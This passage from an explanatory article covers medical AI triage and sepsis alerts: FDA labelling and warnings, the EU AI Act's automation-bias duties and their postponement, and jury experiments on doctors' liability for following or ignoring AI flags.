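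The rules for this software may change. In October 2025, a manufacturer petitioned the FDA to exempt certain radiology AI, including triage software, from review before sale if the makers met extra conditions. Commenting on the petition, the American College of Radiology (ACR) suggested that accreditation could provide safeguards beyond the oversight of manufacturers and devices. Accreditation could affect anchoring because radiologists' responses to an alert depend partly on how their department uses it.

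### Does a label change what a hurried reader does?

Clinicians may not know where regulators have drawn the line, as an FDA warning from stroke care suggests. *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health professionals, covers triage software that looks for blockages in the brain's large arteries. Information from real-world use suggested that some professionals did not know the software was only for prioritising scans. FDA warned that using it to diagnose could lead to missed blockages, injury or death. FDA also reminded readers that a scan without an alert may still show a blockage, and that some products check only certain arteries.

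The letter does not report how often professionals misunderstood the software or whether any patients were harmed. It also does not show that ignorance was the main problem. In Diagnostic Imaging's *FDA Issues Advisory on Use of AI and Machine Learning*, the physician Vivek Bansal suggested that any over-reliance may come from teams trying to do the right thing for a patient under time pressure. If he is right, having another person read the scan would help more than a better label.

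The warning and the result may also reach different people. A hospital's purchasing committee can read that the ImmunoScore must not be the sole basis for a decision, while a doctor sees a red category and a number, and has to click a link for an explanation of the score. A label would be more likely to influence the doctor if its main point appeared beside the result, for example as "about 1 in 3 patients in this category have sepsis".

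### Europe's duty to keep people aware of automation bias

FDA uses the risk of automation bias to help decide which software is a device, while the EU's AI Act addresses that risk through design requirements. Article 14 requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can remain aware of automation bias and can disregard or override its output.

Hospitals will have to wait for this protection because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The original Act put most medical software in the second group.

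Awareness alone may achieve little. In Qazi's first trial, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had been trained to evaluate AI output. Being able to override the software is probably more useful, provided staff have time to do so and are not blamed whenever they do.

### Blame for ignoring a flag, and for following one

Court rulings on AI flags appear to be rare, so the best evidence on blame comes from experiments that ask members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, gave 2,000 US adults a case in which a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's treatment advice and the patient came to harm. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did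 not similarly reduce blame.

The sepsis bundle is standard care for suspected sepsis. If real jurors reason the same way, a doctor who receives a sepsis alert is legally safer giving the bundle than withholding it, even if she has good reason for doubt.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), participants were more likely to side against a radiologist who missed an abnormality if the AI had found it than if the AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them less likely to side against the radiologist.

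That information would matter a great deal for sepsis alerts. Suppose a doctor examines 100 flagged patients, decides that sepsis is unlikely in 70 of them and is wrong about two. A jury would hear about one of those two, along with a record showing when the alert appeared. Unless someone told the jurors that about four in five alerts are false, they might think she had ignored an obvious warning.

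A doctor who follows a wrong flag also takes a legal risk. If the woman's doctor treated her for sepsis and missed the embolism, he could point to the alert and the hospital's protocol. Her lawyer could reply that the software was not meant to be the sole basis for a diagnosis. The label might then do more to shift responsibility from the manufacturer to the doctor than to change how he reasons.

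Some of these pressures work against premature closure. Fear of missing sepsis encourages doctors to start antibiotics, and fear of missing an embolism encourages them to order a CT scan, so a worried doctor may do both. The risk of premature closure is greater when only one of the two diseases triggers an alert. If only sepsis is flagged, the record will have a timestamp showing that the doctor ignored the alert, but nothing to show that they never considered an embolism.

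Payment rules add to the imbalance, because the SEP-1 measure penalises hospitals for incomplete sepsis treatment but not for a missed embolism. In a 2020 position paper endorsed by the American College of Emergency Physicians and other societies, the Infectious Diseases Society of America's main recommendation was to limit SEP-1 to septic shock. That would reduce the pressure to treat for sepsis in patients without septic shock, where doctors have most reason to keep looking for other diagnoses.

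A brief note can protect both the doctor and the patient. For example, "Sepsis flag seen; fever and pulse also fit embolism; left calf swollen; CT ordered" shows that the doctor took the alert seriously and why she doubted it. The ward team can also see that the diagnosis is still open.
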